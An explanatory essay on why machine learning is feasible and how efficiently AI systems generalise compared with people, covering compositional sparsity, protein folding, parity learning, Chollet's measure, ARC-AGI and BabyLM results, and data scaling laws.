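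We can't infer from one success how often such searches fail, because failed attempts on other conjectures are rarely reported. But it is evidence against the idea that AI can only find what people already know or what exhaustive search would uncover. AlphaZero learned its heuristic by playing millions of games under fixed rules, but Fable could not have learned from millions of earlier counterexamples to this conjecture. Patterns from other mathematics that also applied here must have guided its search.

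## What structure in the world makes learning feasible?

Heuristics and learners both need exploitable structure, meaning regularity in a problem or in data that lets a method avoid exhaustive search. The no-free-lunch theorems show that nobody can learn anything in a patternless world, and a bias towards simple rules helps only if a learner can find the simple rules that the world contains. Researchers have proposed several explanations of why a learner can find these rules, and most begin with what happens when a problem has many variables.

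### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a baker has a machine with dials that run from 0 to 1 and wants to know how each combination of settings affects the bread. If small turns of a dial have small effects, the baker can test settings 0.1 apart and assume that nearby settings give similar loaves. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of dials, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. One dial takes about ten tests, two take about 100, and 100 take about 10¹⁰⁰.

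Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give the general formula. A neural network needs about ε^(−d/m) adjustable numbers to approximate any smooth function of d variables to within an error ε. Here m is the number of times the function can be differentiated with well-behaved results, so a larger m means a smoother function. If we know only that the function is smooth, no reasonable method does much better.

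Far fewer adjustable numbers are needed if the function consists of two-variable parts. For example, flour and water might determine how sticky the dough is, yeast and temperature how much gas it produces, and stickiness and gas together how far it rises. Combining 100 dials in pairs, like players in a knockout tournament, takes 99 such parts, each of which needs about ε^(−2/m) adjustable numbers.

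| Function of 100 variables, to within an error of 0.1 | Formula | m = 1 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth function | ε^(−d/m) | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Built from two-variable parts | (d − 1) × ε^(−2/m) | 9,900 | 157 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, which can be large. The tournament has seven rounds, so if each part passes on the errors it receives and adds one of its own, the final error can be seven times that of a single part. Correcting for this raises 9,900 to about 485,000. If each part also doubles the errors it receives, the figure is about 160 million, which is still far less than 10¹⁰⁰.

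A network needs several layers to benefit from this structure. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) shows that four artificial neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy, so about 400 neurons arranged in layers can multiply 100 numbers. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ neurons, or about 10³⁰, to do the same.

### Every efficient program has small parts

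Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators call a function compositionally sparse if it is made of parts that each depend on just a few variables, and the number of parts grows only polynomially. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) proves that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. A later version, *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the AI model GPT-5 as a co-author, extends this result to functions of real numbers at any fixed precision.

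1. When a computer takes one elementary step, each symbol in its memory depends on only a few symbols from the step before.
2. Drawing every symbol at every step, with links to the few it depends on, gives a circuit. Each gate has at most three inputs, and the number of gates is polynomial.
3. A small group of artificial neurons can imitate each gate, so a deep network of polynomial size can compute the whole function.

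If human cognition is efficient computation, then some deep network of polynomial size can reproduce it. This theorem is unsurprising, and it applies to decryption with a fixed key as well as to face recognition, so it cannot explain why face recognition is learnable and decryption isn't.

Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali that, like Kearns and Valiant's later one, rules out a fast algorithm that can learn every small circuit. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Poggio goes further and counts efficient optimisation among the benefits of compositional sparsity. As a general claim, that conflicts with the 1986 result. His own theorem about learning assumes that the training data include the intermediate steps.

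Danhofer and colleagues point out that a learner can learn any efficiently computable function if it gets separate examples of each of its parts. Human writing is full of worked solutions, which supply such examples. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that language models reason better when they write out their steps because each step is then a small, learnable problem.

Without the intermediate steps, ordinary training only partly exploits a function's parts. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, trained networks on functions built from two-variable parts, without showing the networks those parts. Fully connected networks needed substantially more examples than networks whose connections the researchers had fixed in advance to match the parts. The researchers then gave each neuron a position in space, connected only nearby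 neurons, and let training adjust the positions. This cut the error on 32 randomly structured functions by 27%, averaged over training sets of different sizes. The fully connected networks did better on a function that combined many variables at once.

Most of these functions had only eight relevant inputs, so the gap may be a different size in large systems. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) also separates whether a compositional solution exists from whether training can find it, and reports that training finds one only in a narrow range of network shapes.

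### Does physics make learning cheap?

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick point to a more specific kind of structure, the unusual simplicity of the laws of physics, as part of the reason neural networks can classify images with relatively few parameters. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels, a number with 2.4 million digits. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate entry for each picture, yet networks with a few million parameters do the job well.

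Their example is a microphone that records air pressure, say 1,000 times. A formula for how probable each recording is could need any number of coefficients. In physics, such formulas usually multiply only a few quantities at a time. If this one multiplies at most two readings at a time, it has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact directly, because physical influences are local, about 2,000 remain. If the same rule also applies at every moment, three are enough.

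Lin and colleagues add that nature often produces complicated data through a series of simple steps. For example, about ten numbers describing the early universe determine the pattern of its density. That pattern determines the radiation that reaches us, which satellites record as roughly a trillion measurements. Lin and colleagues prove that one can infer the original numbers as well as possible by undoing these steps one at a time. A deep network can do this, with different layers undoing different steps.

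This argument explains why a small network could represent the answer, but Lin and colleagues deliberately leave aside how quickly training finds it. They also admit that even a very simple physical system can produce complicated data if we observe only some of the variables, or a scrambled version of them. The argument is weakest for language, since no one can derive the statistics of English from particle physics. Lin and colleagues simply expect text and drawings to resemble the natural data that inspired them more than they resemble random data.

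### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A chain of 150 amino acids has about 300 angles that can vary, and if each has ten distinguishable settings, the chain has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave this figure in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024). At a trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take 10²⁸⁸ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet proteins can fold in milliseconds. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out this contrast in 1969 and concluded that proteins do not search at random.

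A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. If the best setting for each angle didn't depend on the others, 3,000 trials would find the best shape. Real angles affect each other, so the difficulty depends on how they interact.

Theorists used a simplified model to prove that protein folding is hard. The model treats a protein as a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid, and some of the beads are hydrophobic. The best fold puts as many pairs of hydrophobic beads as possible next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold for arbitrary strings is NP-hard.

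Living things need only some chains of amino acids to fold. A protein that folds slowly or unreliably is usually of little use to a cell, so natural selection has favoured chains that fold well. The proteins in our bodies are therefore fairly easy cases of the folding problem.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned the patterns in this set from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined experimentally. It also compares each protein with related proteins in other species. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 90. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may become unstable until another mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, which suggests that they are close in the folded protein.

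In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that the entrants had not seen, AlphaFold 2 typically placed atoms to within about an atom's width. DeepMind later used it to predict the structures of over 200 million proteins. AlphaFold predicts how evolved chains fold and gives no guarantee for arbitrary ones, so its success is consistent with the NP-hardness proof. AlphaFold's accuracy fell considerably when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

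AlphaFold 2 also predicts a protein's finished shape without showing how the chain folds into it, and some proteins have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 gives a static snapshot, while AlphaFold 3 covers interactions between pairs of molecules (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). Modelling the long cascades of interactions in a living cell is a much bigger task.

### Hassabis's conjecture

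Hassabis ended his lecture by conjecturing that a learning algorithm on a classical (non-quantum) computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. His evidence includes AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go, a game with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. In both cases, a learned model narrowed down an enormous search.

In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis gives a reason for expecting this to generalise. He argues that natural things that last have survived some kind of selection, and that such selection leaves patterns a neural network can learn. For example, evolution shaped proteins, weather shaped mountains, and unstable orbits disappeared long ago. He also mentions Veo, a DeepMind model that learned from videos alone to make realistic videos of flowing liquids.

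The reason is suggestive but incomplete, because surviving for a long time doesn't make a thing predictable from anything else. A coastline may keep its shape for centuries, but we still have to survey it to know its shape. The successes are also a biased sample. According to his lecture, a suitable problem for AI has a huge search space, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. DeepMind looks for problems like that, so we can learn little from its results about natural patterns that lack these features.

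Hassabis also connects his conjecture with P versus NP. He told Manyika that he suspects P ≠ NP, but that heavy computation in advance can give approximately optimal answers to some very hard questions in polynomial time. He said people don't normally consider such computation in this context, but Richard Karp and Richard Lipton studied a version of it in 1980: circuits prepared in advance for each input size, with no limit on preparation time. If polynomial-size circuits of this kind could solve NP-hard problems, the consequences would strike most theorists as almost as implausible as P = NP. Preparation therefore probably doesn't make these problems tractable in the worst case. It helped AlphaFold because proteins have a lot in common.

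Walczak makes a different objection in a personal blog post, *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, arguing that people deal with novelty through intuition or taste, without exhaustive search, and that nobody knows how to reproduce this in a computer. But AlphaGo also avoids exhaustive search, and not knowing how to build something is poor evidence that it is impossible.

The conjecture is hard to test because "pattern", "nature" and "efficiently" are all vague. If a pattern is just whatever a learner can find, the conjecture is true by definition. A counterexample would have to be a natural process that no classical learner could learn to a stated accuracy without resources that grow faster than any polynomial. Researchers would need to prove this for the cases that actually occur in nature, probably using an assumption like those in cryptography, because one method's failure wouldn't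 show that every method must fail.

Ciphers already meet most of these conditions. Hassabis accepts that the conjecture may fail for man-made or abstract problems, such as factoring large numbers. But people are part of nature, so this exception needs some justification. A quantum system that classical computers cannot simulate efficiently would be a clearer counterexample.

### Patterns that training misses

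A problem can have simple structure that a particular method cannot use. Parity rules, the odd-or-even rules in Hirahara's proof, are an example. Suppose a clerk has secretly picked about half of the 100 boxes on a form and accepts the form if an odd number of the picked boxes are ticked. If applicants tick boxes at random, slightly more than 100 forms with the clerk's decisions are nearly always enough for Gaussian elimination to find the picked boxes, which takes about a million steps.

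Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each number in the direction that reduces the error. Here, almost no direction helps, because a guess that is right about 99 boxes and wrong about one agrees with the clerk on exactly half of all possible forms, just like a guess that is wrong about fifty. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of picked boxes, and the right one typically changes the gradient by only about one part in 2⁵⁰. Detecting an effect that small among random variation would take around 2¹⁰⁰ forms. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah analysed this failure in 2017. In their experiments, networks did no better than chance once the inputs had about 30 bits.

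A similar rule is easy to learn if the learner can find its boxes one at a time. Suppose a ticked box counts as +1 and a blank one as −1, and the clerk's score is A + A×B + A×B×C, where A, B and C are three unknown boxes out of 100. If the score were only A×B×C, a learner might have to consider all 161,700 sets of three boxes. With the extra terms, box A affects the average score by itself, so the learner can find A among 100 boxes, then B among the remaining 99 and C among the remaining 98, in at most 297 checks. Functions like this are called staircase functions. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that gradient descent can learn them in polynomial time if it trains a suitable network one layer at a time. They suggest that the real problems on which deep networks succeed may have a similar property.

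Showing the intermediate steps also helps. If the clerk wrote "odd" or "even" after each box, the trainee would only have to notice which ticks changed the word, and a few forms would be enough.

Cryptographers design ciphers to give no partial clues about the key. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right should decrypt a message to gibberish, just as a random key would. A parity rule also gives no partial clues, but a learner can find it by Gaussian elimination, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a good cipher.

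Chaotic systems are difficult for another reason. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. A learner could find this rule from a handful of examples. But a small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so a measurement accurate to 15 decimal places is useless for prediction after about 50 steps. Making the measurement 1,000 times as precise adds only about ten steps. The calculation is compositionally sparse, since each step is simple, but repeating the steps magnifies the error. Hassabis accepts that chaotic systems could be hard to model. Veo's realistic splashes don't settle whether they are, because simulated water, like simulated weather, can look realistic without predicting what will actually happen.

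### Which of these limits matter for AGI?

People cannot break good ciphers or make accurate long-range weather forecasts either, so these problems are no obstacle to AGI. Human behaviour is also far more structured than the arbitrary data in hardness proofs, as Guerzhoy argued.

Hardly anyone would spot a parity rule by looking at stamped forms, but a mathematician who suspected one could write down the equations and solve them. An AI system could match this by considering the possibility and running the right program, without using gradient descent to discover the rule. Current AI systems can write such programs.

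Skills whose intermediate steps nobody records may pose a greater difficulty. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. Hospital records contain the readings and the outcome, but not the small observations that led to the nurse's judgement. A network that learns only from the records could face something closer to a parity rule than a staircase. The skill is learnable, since the nurse presumably had partial clues while learning, such as a change in skin colour or a colleague's remark, but those clues may be missing from the data. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question how much of this intermediate information a learner needs.

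## How efficiently do current AI systems generalise, compared with people?

The nurse learned from the patients seen in one career, while a network might need records from many hospitals to do as well. But the nurse started the job with years of other experience and a brain shaped by evolution. A fair comparison has to count what each learner started with as well as the examples it learned from. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) proposes a way to do this.

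### Chollet's measure

Chollet turns the idea of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition into a score, which is an average over a chosen range of tasks. Each task contributes

value × skill × G / (P + E),

averaged over the different ways its training might go. Chollet measures G, P and E against the length of the task's solution, meaning the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

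- Skill is the level of performance that counts as having learned the task, and value is how much we care about it.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If it fails to absorb something, that information counts again the next time it comes up.
- G stands for generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the system's priors with the shortest program that does perfectly in training. G is high when the test differs a lot from the training.

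Suppose the shortest program for the housing clerk's rule is 1,000 bits long. One trainee already has 200 of these bits and gets another 500 from stamped forms. The other 300 concern kinds of form that did not come up in training but that the trainee must still be ready for. Then G / (P + E) is 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.43. A slower trainee starts with the same knowledge but needs to see the same information several times, which might raise E to 1.3 and lower the result to 0.2. A third trainee comes from an office with almost the same rule, so P is 0.9, while E and G are 0.05 each. The result is about 0.05, by far the lowest of the three, even though this trainee is the best at the job on the first day.

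So the measure separates intelligence from skill, as Chollet intended. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that this kind of efficiency is all we mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. The formula leaves out computing time, so a learner could spend a million years thinking about each form without lowering its score. Chollet suggests that others could add terms for computation, time or energy.

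### From grid puzzles to games

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to hold P and E roughly constant. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. To keep the priors similar for people and machines, the puzzles use no words or learned symbols. They require only what psychologists think people know from birth, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count small numbers.

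| Test | Task | People | Best AI result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from about three examples | About 64% on average on the public puzzles | Effectively solved |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | Untrained people can solve every puzzle | 91.25% in the prize competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game | People can complete every game | 100% if the model keeps its reasoning between moves, 81.2% if it keeps only notes |

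Older scores are a poor guide, because AI systems have mastered each test faster than the one before. ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that now runs the tests, reported that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. By late 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* described the test as effectively solved. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition score of 2025 was 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Chen's system had to run offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not use a large commercial model during the test.

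ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring experience directly, because it counts moves. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than the baseline.

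The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 and had reached only 7.78% by July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on one setting the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems, even when they succeeded, would need much more exploration than people.

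### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Part of this jump came from the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% in the standard set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gap for the earlier GPT-5.6.

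Zeng and colleagues used software that makes the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. But they reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which a person playing for the first time can't do.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone. But the more generous set-up seems a fairer comparison with people, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

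People are still far more cost-efficient than AI systems. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same sum would have bought nearly 1,500 attempts, many more than there are games in the test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% for $2,986 on the public games, which developers can study in advance.

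ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of life. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that need new ideas.

### Learning within a prompt

GPT-6 Astra learned each game within its prompt, the material available to a model while it works, without retraining its network. This kind of learning can be quick. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it did clearly worse in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that, in the models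 they tested, almost all the benefit came from the book's example sentences and hardly any from its explanations of grammar.

Whether this makes the model an efficient learner depends on what we count as the learner. If the learner is the trained model, its experience of a game is a few hundred moves, and P includes everything relevant that it learned in training. If the learner is the training method, starting from a network with random settings, its experience is trillions of words. Chollet's 2019 paper treats the training method as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product, but at that time trained networks could learn very little from a prompt.

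Even on the first view, a model that matches people's moves does not necessarily match their intelligence on Chollet's measure. Nobody has measured P for GPT-6 Astra, and it may be much larger than a person's. Chollet warned that developers can achieve a high score with unlimited practice material, and recommended tasks for which nobody can produce new examples at will. Developers can now generate puzzles and simple games in bulk, so the ARC-AGI tests no longer meet this condition very well. Irrelevant knowledge is less of a problem because P counts only what bears on the task. A model is hardly penalised for knowing tax law, for example.

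Some researchers keep P small by training only on the puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It learned from about 1,000 puzzles and got 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a larger network, with 76 million adjustable numbers, that was also trained from scratch and reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, use no neural network. Their program searches for short rules with the help of hand-written pattern detectors, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. These scores are much lower than Chen's, and Vakde considers the puzzles still unsolved as a test of learning from little data.

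### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear or read up to about 100 million words by adolescence. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is worth about three quarters of a word in English, so this is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times a child's total. The leading American companies no longer publish how many tokens they train their models on.

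The ratio doesn't measure how much more efficiently children learn, because they also see, touch and act. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over four years, two eyes would send about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about the size of 36 trillion tokens of text. But most of this is repetitive, and children born blind still become fluent speakers, so vision can't explain most of the gap in learning language. It may matter more for common sense. Acting may matter too, because a child can drop a cup to see what happens, whereas a model in training usually gets whatever text comes next.

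Children also benefit from evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters, which a computer could store in 750 megabytes, and only some of it concerns the brain. This is far too little to hold what an adult knows. Chollet argues that evolution can pass on only what stays true for a very long time, so most inborn knowledge should be old and shared with other animals. But even a short assumption can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as knowing about the clerk's three sets of conditions did for the trainee.

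The third objection is that models learn far more than any one person does. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, along with programming, law, medicine and much else. Chollet's rule for a fair comparison is to fix a level of skill that both learners can reach and compare how much experience each needs to reach it. By this rule, the gap depends heavily on the skill. In 2021, Yian Zhang, Alex Warstadt and colleagues found that language models learn most of the grammar tested from 10 to 100 million words, but need billions for common-sense knowledge.

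### Models raised on a child's ration

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits language models to roughly as many words as a child encounters, with at most 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a harder version. One of its tests uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 round, was correct on about 86% of pairs after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million. Individual people agree with the intended answers about 89% of the time.

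After training on 100 million words, the same model scored only about 58% on a test of basic knowledge about objects, people and space, where guessing would score 50%. So models trained on about as many words as a child encounters come close to people on grammar but remain far behind on common sense. People seldom write down what everyone can see, so this knowledge is missing from text for the same reason as the nurse's unrecorded observations. In 2024, no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models, although pictures are an obvious way to supply the missing information.

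The models also trained on the same limited text many times, and the organisers found that entries which used more computation tended to do better. For the 2025 round, they limited training to ten passes through the text. A child hears most sentences once, although nobody knows how often the brain replays them.

### What does more data buy?

A data scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's errors shrink as its training data grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

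loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of training tokens. No amount of training removes the first term, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and only the third depends on the amount of training data.

Halving the third term requires D to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the third term about 0.16. Reducing it to 0.08 would take about 17 trillion tokens and lower the total loss from 1.94 to 1.86. Halving it again would take about 200 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all the public text people have written comes to roughly 300 trillion tokens.

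These exponents describe older models, and the leading companies don't publish the exponents for their current ones. A 2020 law from OpenAI had a data exponent of 0.095, which would mean about 1,500 times the data for each halving, but it had no floor on the loss, so it is not directly comparable with Hoffmann's. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reanalysed Hoffmann's results in 2024, they got 0.37 instead of 0.28, which means about 6.6 times the data for each halving. Each exponent also applies to a particular way of training on a particular kind of text, not to learning in general, and a better method can reach the same loss with less data.

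### Little data and plenty of computation

Konwoo Kim, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford looked for such a method in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They limited themselves to 200 million tokens, not much more than an adolescent has heard, but set no limit on computation. The usual approach is to train a larger model with more passes through the text. Past a certain point this makes predictions worse, because the model starts to memorise the text.

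They strengthened weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's adjustable numbers towards zero and discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual level. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, so that their individual errors partly cancelled out. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, this combination would match the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much data. They then trained a single network, one eighth the size of the group, to imitate the group, which kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. In early 2026 a small company, Q Labs, also averaged several very large networks and reported needing a tenth of the usual data when training on 100 million tokens.

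By Hoffmann's formula, using data five times as efficiently removes a little over a third of the data-limited part of the loss. That is a large gain from a few changes to a standard method, and suggests the standard method wasted data because data used to be plentiful. It still leaves models far from a child's common sense. Both experiments were small, and Kim and colleagues can only predict from their own scaling laws that the saving would continue with more data.

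### Getting more from each experiment

In research, a learner often has too few experiments to learn from. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 language models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a model. Each person or model described experiments in words. A separate AI system, shared by all participants, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

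Their main measure is how much computation a researcher's experiments need to reach a given result. If the best expert attempt at a problem reaches a certain score after 40 hours of chip time and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, mostly because of the experts' salaries.

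This measures efficiency in the use of experiments and leaves out much that Chollet would count, including Opus 5.5's training data and its thinking, which was limited only by a 120-hour deadline. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject beforehand and could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results.

Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. The newest models have therefore improved mainly by reaching good results faster. They also experiment less carefully than the strongest experts, who first measured how much a result varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

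Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published methods. None of these solutions, and none of the experts', contained a component that was new to the literature.

The problems were unusual in that a researcher could get a quick, reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so nobody knows how much they would have slowed down without them.

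## Does AGI require more efficient generalisation, or can scale make up for it?

If AGI means acquiring skills as efficiently as people do, as Chollet and ARC Prize see it, then it requires efficient generalisation by definition. If it instead means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, the answer depends on whether developers can supply enough data and computing power to make up for slow learning, and whether some human tasks require fast learning.

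Chollet accepts that developers can get a high score on a known task if they have unlimited training data. He uses this to argue against measuring intelligence by skill. But if AGI is defined by performance, it supports the view that scale can make up for inefficient generalisation, at least on tasks that developers have thought to train on.

### Sutskever, Sutton and the case for scale

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, thinks poor generalisation is the fundamental problem with today's models. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expect the second student to have the better career,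 and Sutskever thinks models are like the first. He doubted that 100 times the scale would transform everything.

Evolution might explain the human advantage. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which help a teenager learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn algebra and programming well, which our ancestors did not need, so he suspects that human brains have a better way of learning. This is plausible but doesn't quite follow, because a beginner at algebra may reuse much older abilities, such as keeping track of objects or planning a route. The advantage could still be very general inherited knowledge.

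Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), objects instead that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He told Patel this in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*), and described the method that scales as "You try things, you see what works." He accepts scale, but wants systems to gather their own data by acting, because the supply of human text is limited.

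Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulator. Every learner therefore has to use rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Sutton argues that a language model cannot do this, because the numbers it learned in training stay fixed while people use it.

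Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for scale in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that spending more brings continuous and predictable gains. If so, each equal gain costs several times as much as the last. But Altman added that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year.

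Patel takes a position in between. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton wants. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

### How much inefficiency can scale absorb?

The housing office example gives a rough answer. A trainee who correctly assumed that the clerk used three sets of conditions needed about 3,200 forms. The method with the long list of statements needed about 8.6 million, almost 2,700 times as many. Suppose a country has 5,000 housing offices, and each handles 50 forms a day on 250 days a year. Each office could train its own efficient trainee, or the country could train one inefficient program on forms from every office and then copy it.

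| | A trainee in every office | One program with copies in every office |
|---|---|---|
| All offices use the same rule | 16 million forms in total, ready in 13 weeks | 8.6 million forms in total, ready in 7 weeks |
| Every office has its own rule | 3,200 forms per office, ready in 13 weeks | 8.6 million forms per office, ready in about 690 years |

If the offices share a rule, the program is ready sooner and uses less data overall, but otherwise it is useless. The program is equally inefficient in both cases, so whether scale can compensate depends not only on how many examples a learner needs but also on how many workers can use the same lesson and how quickly examples arrive.

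Knowledge of language is useful to nearly every worker. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Qwen3 trained on about 270,000 times as many words as a child encounters by adolescence. Divided among two billion agents, its training text would come to about 13,500 words each, the length of a long short story.

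Wasteful training can also produce an efficient learner. Suppose every office has its own rule, but each rule consists of three sets of conditions. A program that studied thousands of offices might discover this pattern, and could then learn a new office's rule from about as many forms as the trainee needed. GPT-6 Astra may be an example, since it presumably trained on trillions of words but then learned unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people do.

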